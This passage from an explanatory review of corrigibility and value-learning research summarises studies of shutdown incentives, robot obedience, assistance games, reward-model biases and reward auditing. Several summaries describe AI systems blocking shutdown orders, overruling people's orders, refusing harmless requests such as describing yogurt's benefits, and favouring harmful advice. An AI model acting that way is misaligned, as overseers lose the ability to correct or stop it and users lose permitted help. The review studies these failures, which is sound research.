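In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) tries to make a machine accept edits without making it worse at its task. Hudson objects that Thornley's method can reduce performance and that it treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as a certainty. Hudson instead changes how the machine scores its actions.

The method lets the machine refuse any edit or shutdown without penalty. It scores each action by how well the machine would expect to do under its original goal if it took that action and then refused. The machine receives this score whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus for accepting. It must also be myopic, meaning that it optimizes only the score for its current action.

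In Hudson's example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a target. It may receive an order to shut down on the direct path, but it can take a detour to a button that blocks such orders.

| Action | Score under the original goal | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly and accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Block the orders first, then refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
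| Block the orders first, then accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Before the change, the robot does best by refusing to shut down. If designers only banned refusals, it would take the detour to the button. After the change, it goes directly to the target and accepts a shutdown if the order comes. Hudson proves that this works for every goal that places no intrinsic value on which goal the machine has. Until someone sends an edit, the machine serves its original goal as well as it would have without the change.

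The guarantee requires the machine to be myopic in the way Hudson describes, to lose nothing by refusing an edit, and to be able to predict what would happen if it refused. Hudson notes that the machine has no strict reason not to block edits in some other way if doing so has no downside for it, so designers have to make disrupting the channel for edits at least slightly worse for the machine than leaving it alone.

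Bob's robot calculated that an edit to its prior would lose him 300 points a year. After Hudson's change, it would accept the edit because its score would no longer include that loss. But its beliefs about Bob would still come from the same prior, so it would keep buying him cigarettes until somebody noticed the mistake and sent the edit.

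## What have experiments with learning systems shown?

In theory, a value learner loses its reason to defer as it gets better at predicting people's decisions, and its inductive bias determines what it concludes about anything their behaviour doesn't reveal. Researchers have observed both effects in learning systems, but most of their experiments used simulated people, and none was designed to test how a system handles values it can never identify.

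### Obedience over repeated orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates a person who gives a robot one order per round, which the robot may follow or ignore. She chooses among ten actions, each with ten features, and an action's value to her is a weighted sum of its features. The robot can see the features but must infer her weights from her orders. She also makes mistakes. If one of two actions is better by two points, she orders it only about 73 per cent of the time.

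After each order, the robot re-estimates her weights and takes the action that scores highest. Milli and colleagues defined obedience as the probability that this is the action she ordered. Obedience fell as the robot learned, until the robot followed her orders only when they were the best she could have given. If there were only two actions, one worth two points more to her than the other, a robot that knew her weights would obey 73 per cent of the time and overrule her otherwise. On average, she would score 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 points more per round than with a robot that always obeyed.

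Even 73 per cent overstates how much this robot defers. It would have taken the same action if she had said nothing, so following her order shows only that they agree. The simulations also had no off switch, and the robot never had to decide whether to ask.

However many orders a person gives, one ambiguity about her values remains. If the weights she places on them were all twice as large and her choices twice as noisy, she would be just as likely to give the same orders. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot using the weights that make her orders most probable will act the same way however noisy it assumes she is, so this ambiguity does not keep the robot obedient.

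The robot was less obedient than it should have been if its model omitted features that the human cared about. An order she gives because of a missing feature looks like a mistake to the robot. In an extreme case, no weights in its model can justify the order, and the robot will refuse it even in the first round. Suppose a robot describes small, medium and large portions of rice only by size, as −1, 0 and +1. If her weight on size is positive, the large portion is best, and if it is negative, the small one is. The robot will never prefer the medium portion, however often she asks for it.

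A robot whose list of features left out some that mattered to the person giving orders could serve her worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the list included irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more often than it would have with the right list, and still served her better than one that always obeyed. After enough orders, though, it would learn that the extra features didn't matter, and its obedience would fall to the same level as with the right list. Milli and colleagues recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

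The trial period that Carey criticised worked in these simulations. A robot that used its first ten orders to check its model did better than one without the check when the model was missing features, and equally well when the model had them all.

### An assistant that infers what people are building

Most earlier experiments with assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks, that had more than 10^400 possible goals. Only the person sees a plan of the house they are building. The pair gains a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses a point for each wrong one.

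AssistanceZero uses a neural network that predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, it searches through possible sequences of moves and averages each move's reward over the houses the network predicts are possible. Its uncertainty is explicit because its designers gave the network a separate output for the goal and trained it on houses with known plans.

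A simulated builder needed 245 actions to build a house alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26 per cent of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3 per cent. People recruited by Laidlaw and colleagues rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper.

Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break several others. This is encouraging, but the study measured helpfulness, and its evidence about corrections comes from observations and participants' comments. The assistant also had no off switch. The builder's goal becomes clearer with every block she places, so the assistant's uncertainty about that goal is temporary.

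Laidlaw and colleagues tried a variant with another training method, rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This made it slightly more active, but they warn that such an assistant might have a reason to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

### Steering a robot with one block

If a robot's prior is strong enough, a person may be unable to correct it at all. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) demonstrate this with a smaller building task in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks. Each will add one more, and the person goes first. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block scores +1 and each wrong one −1.

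If she wants the wide shape, she has to place her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, the side and the top are equally good, so a robot that assumes she is only building expects her to choose the side half the time. A block at the side therefore doubles the robot's odds that she wants the wide shape. A robot that started at 25 per cent moves to 40 per cent, which is still below half, so it puts its own block on top. If she starts with the top, the robot puts its block at the side. It finishes the tall shape either way, so she can't get the wide one whenever the robot's starting probability that she wants it is below one third.

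The problem disappears if the robot assumes that she also chooses her move to inform it. Someone who wanted the tall shape would then start with the top, because that is the least ambiguous move, so a block at the side must mean she wants the wide shape. If she is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of this even if it first thought the wide shape very unlikely.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot corrigible because she can get it to build either shape, whatever it believed at first. Their results measure her ability to steer the robot towards a goal, but don't show whether it would let her stop it. They calculated the robot's behaviour using models of people, with no human participants.

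Her control can also leave her worse off if the assumption is wrong. Someone who wants the tall shape and isn't thinking about the robot will start at the side half the time, and the robot will then build the wrong shape. If there is a 25 per cent chance that such a person wants the wide shape, she gets 1.25 points on average from this robot and 1.5 from the one she couldn't correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to what people do even if its model of them is inaccurate.

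### How reward models fill gaps in feedback

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a network that scores answers. They first train the reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to give answers with high scores. People compare only a small fraction of possible answers, so something other than these comparisons has to determine the remaining scores.

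Earlier research had found that when training fits more than one goal, an agent can learn one its designers did not intend. In one experiment, an agent learned to play levels of a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran to the right anyway, because "get the coin" and "go right" had fitted its training equally well. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Other researchers trained several reward models on the same comparisons and treated disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), such ensembles cope better with unfamiliar cases but still have blind spots that a language model can exploit.

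More recent work has traced some of these blind spots to the language model from which developers build the reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each one score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models ranked words about individual goals, such as "success", higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher than the Llama models did. On average, the Gemma models' ten best words included five about relationships and none about individual goals, while the Llama models' ten best included 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about individual goals.

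Differences in feedback can't explain this. One developer trained a Gemma model, which put "Love" first, and a Llama model, which put "Freedom" first, on the same comparisons. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the underlying language models before any reward training. It also appeared when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. They describe it as surprisingly durable across different sources and amounts of data. An ensemble of models all built from Llama could therefore agree on an answer because they share a bias.

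The usual mathematics of this training suggests how the original language model can settle what feedback leaves open. In the ideal case, the trained model gives an answer *y* with a probability proportional to

(original probability of *y*) × e^(β × reward of *y*),

where β determines how strongly training follows the reward. Suppose the original model answers "freedom" 60 per cent of the time and "love" 20 per cent, and the reward model scores them equally. "Freedom" will remain three times as likely as "love" however strongly training follows the reward. (These figures are only for illustration.) The original probabilities work like the prior that kept Harriet's odds at 95 to 5, except that they are probabilities of answers and not of what people value.

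One-word questions are a narrow test, and neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer. More feedback could also remove the difference, since people can say which word they prefer. The experiments by Christian and colleagues show that bias determined the response where feedback had not yet done so. This is a weaker finding than showing that bias determines the response where no feedback could.

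*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports experiments that trained reward models and language models on the same 1,000 pairs of answers, in which harmful advice was ranked above sound advice on eight subjects, including medicine, law and home repairs. The pairs fit both a preference for bad advice on those subjects and a general preference for harmful answers. The preference for harm spread to open-ended questions on other matters, which didn't happen in a benign control.

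Two reward models meant to measure the same thing can also disagree about ordinary questions. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), some language models trained mainly to be harmless refused to describe the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while another harmlessness reward model gave them negative ones. The two may have learned from different data, so bias may not be the only cause of the disagreement. But even a single reward model can reverse its ranking of two answers after a rewording that keeps their meaning, according to *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026).

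Researchers are trying to predict these effects. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) works out how earlier training affects what very simple networks learn from new data. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) studies when training on some values changes behaviour related to others, and cites a finding that training on various beneficial values made models more sycophantic.

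### Inferring a language model's values from its behaviour

Anyone who wants to know what a language model has learned to value faces the same problem as a value learner, because many reward functions fit the same answers. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write less toxic text, with an automatic toxicity classifier supplying the reward, so they knew the true reward. They then tried to recover it by comparing the trained model's answers with the original model's.

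Bou and colleagues' method gives each feature of a text a weight. It starts with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero for every weight and updates it in several rounds. They use the spread of the posterior to measure how ambiguous the reward function still is, and report that the spread shrank from round to round. When they trained the original model on the recovered reward, its toxicity fell by about as much as when they trained it on the true reward. This is good evidence that the recovered reward works for the task they inferred it from, but ambiguity usually causes harm in new situations.

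The spread can shrink while an ambiguity remains. Suppose insults and capital letters always appear together in the training data. The data can then determine the sum of their two weights, but not how it divides between them. In an exact calculation, the variance of each weight would never fall below half its starting value. Bou and colleagues use a common approximation that treats the weights as independent, which here would let both variances fall towards zero. The audit could then report confidence about a text with capital letters and no insults, although the data don't determine its score.

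*IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function from the way training changed a model's behaviour, and acknowledges that more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. *Learning from Failures* (2025) claims that paying special attention to failures provably reduces this ambiguity. Even an accurate reward function might not be enough to predict what a machine will do in a new situation, because behaviour also reveals only part of an agent's beliefs about how the world works, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) explains.

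### Trained networks and probabilities over values

The off-switch theorems assume that a machine has probabilities over possible reward functions. An ordinary reward model need not contain such probabilities, and gives each answer a single score. If the scores imply a 60 per cent chance that a person prefers one answer to another, people may be divided or the network may have seen too little evidence, and the number is the same either way. A language model trained to maximise the score gets no reward for finding out which is true, unless its training also rewards it for asking.

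In a related criticism, Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual training doesn't encourage language models to stay uncertain about a user's goals, and that rewarding single, highly rated replies discourages clarifying questions. They suggest training language models in assistance games instead, but haven't yet done so.

A network might still behave as if it were weighing several possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues turned off AssistanceZero's search after training, so the network chose its moves directly instead of averaging over possible houses. It built 27.3 per cent of the house without the search and 27.0 per cent with it. An observer who saw only its moves couldn't tell whether it was calculating with probabilities.

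Networks can also learn to defer for reasons unrelated to uncertainty about values. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) added a control layer to an already trained agent, which they left unchanged. At each step, the layer either lets the agent act or asks for oversight, while an overseer either trusts it or steps in. In one test, the agent's usual route across a grid led through lava. The layer learned to ask for oversight near the lava and let the agent act elsewhere, and the agent reached its goal safely. The overseer didn't know the goal and picked at random among the moves that avoided the lava.

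Overman and Bayati also report fewer safety violations in tests with software tools, where one language model controlled the agent and another played the overseer. In both tests, the incentive to ask came from penalties the designers had set for unsafe actions. That incentive could remain even if the layer had complete information about what the overseer wanted, because the agent underneath remained unsafe. The overseer could step in only when asked, so the tests measured how readily the layer asked for help, not whether it would accept a correction it hadn't requested.

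No experiment appears to have isolated values that are permanently unidentifiable. To test the optimists' hope, researchers would need two reward functions that predict the same behaviour in every situation but disagree about whether the machine should act or stop. They would have to train a learner until it predicted a person's decisions as well as possible, then check whether it still let her stop it. They could do this in a simulation with the chess player's mirrored pair, varying the probability that the learner initially gives to each explanation. A trained network would be harder to test because it may contain no such probability to set. Researchers could try to influence its bias through its earlier training, but would then have to work out what that training had changed.
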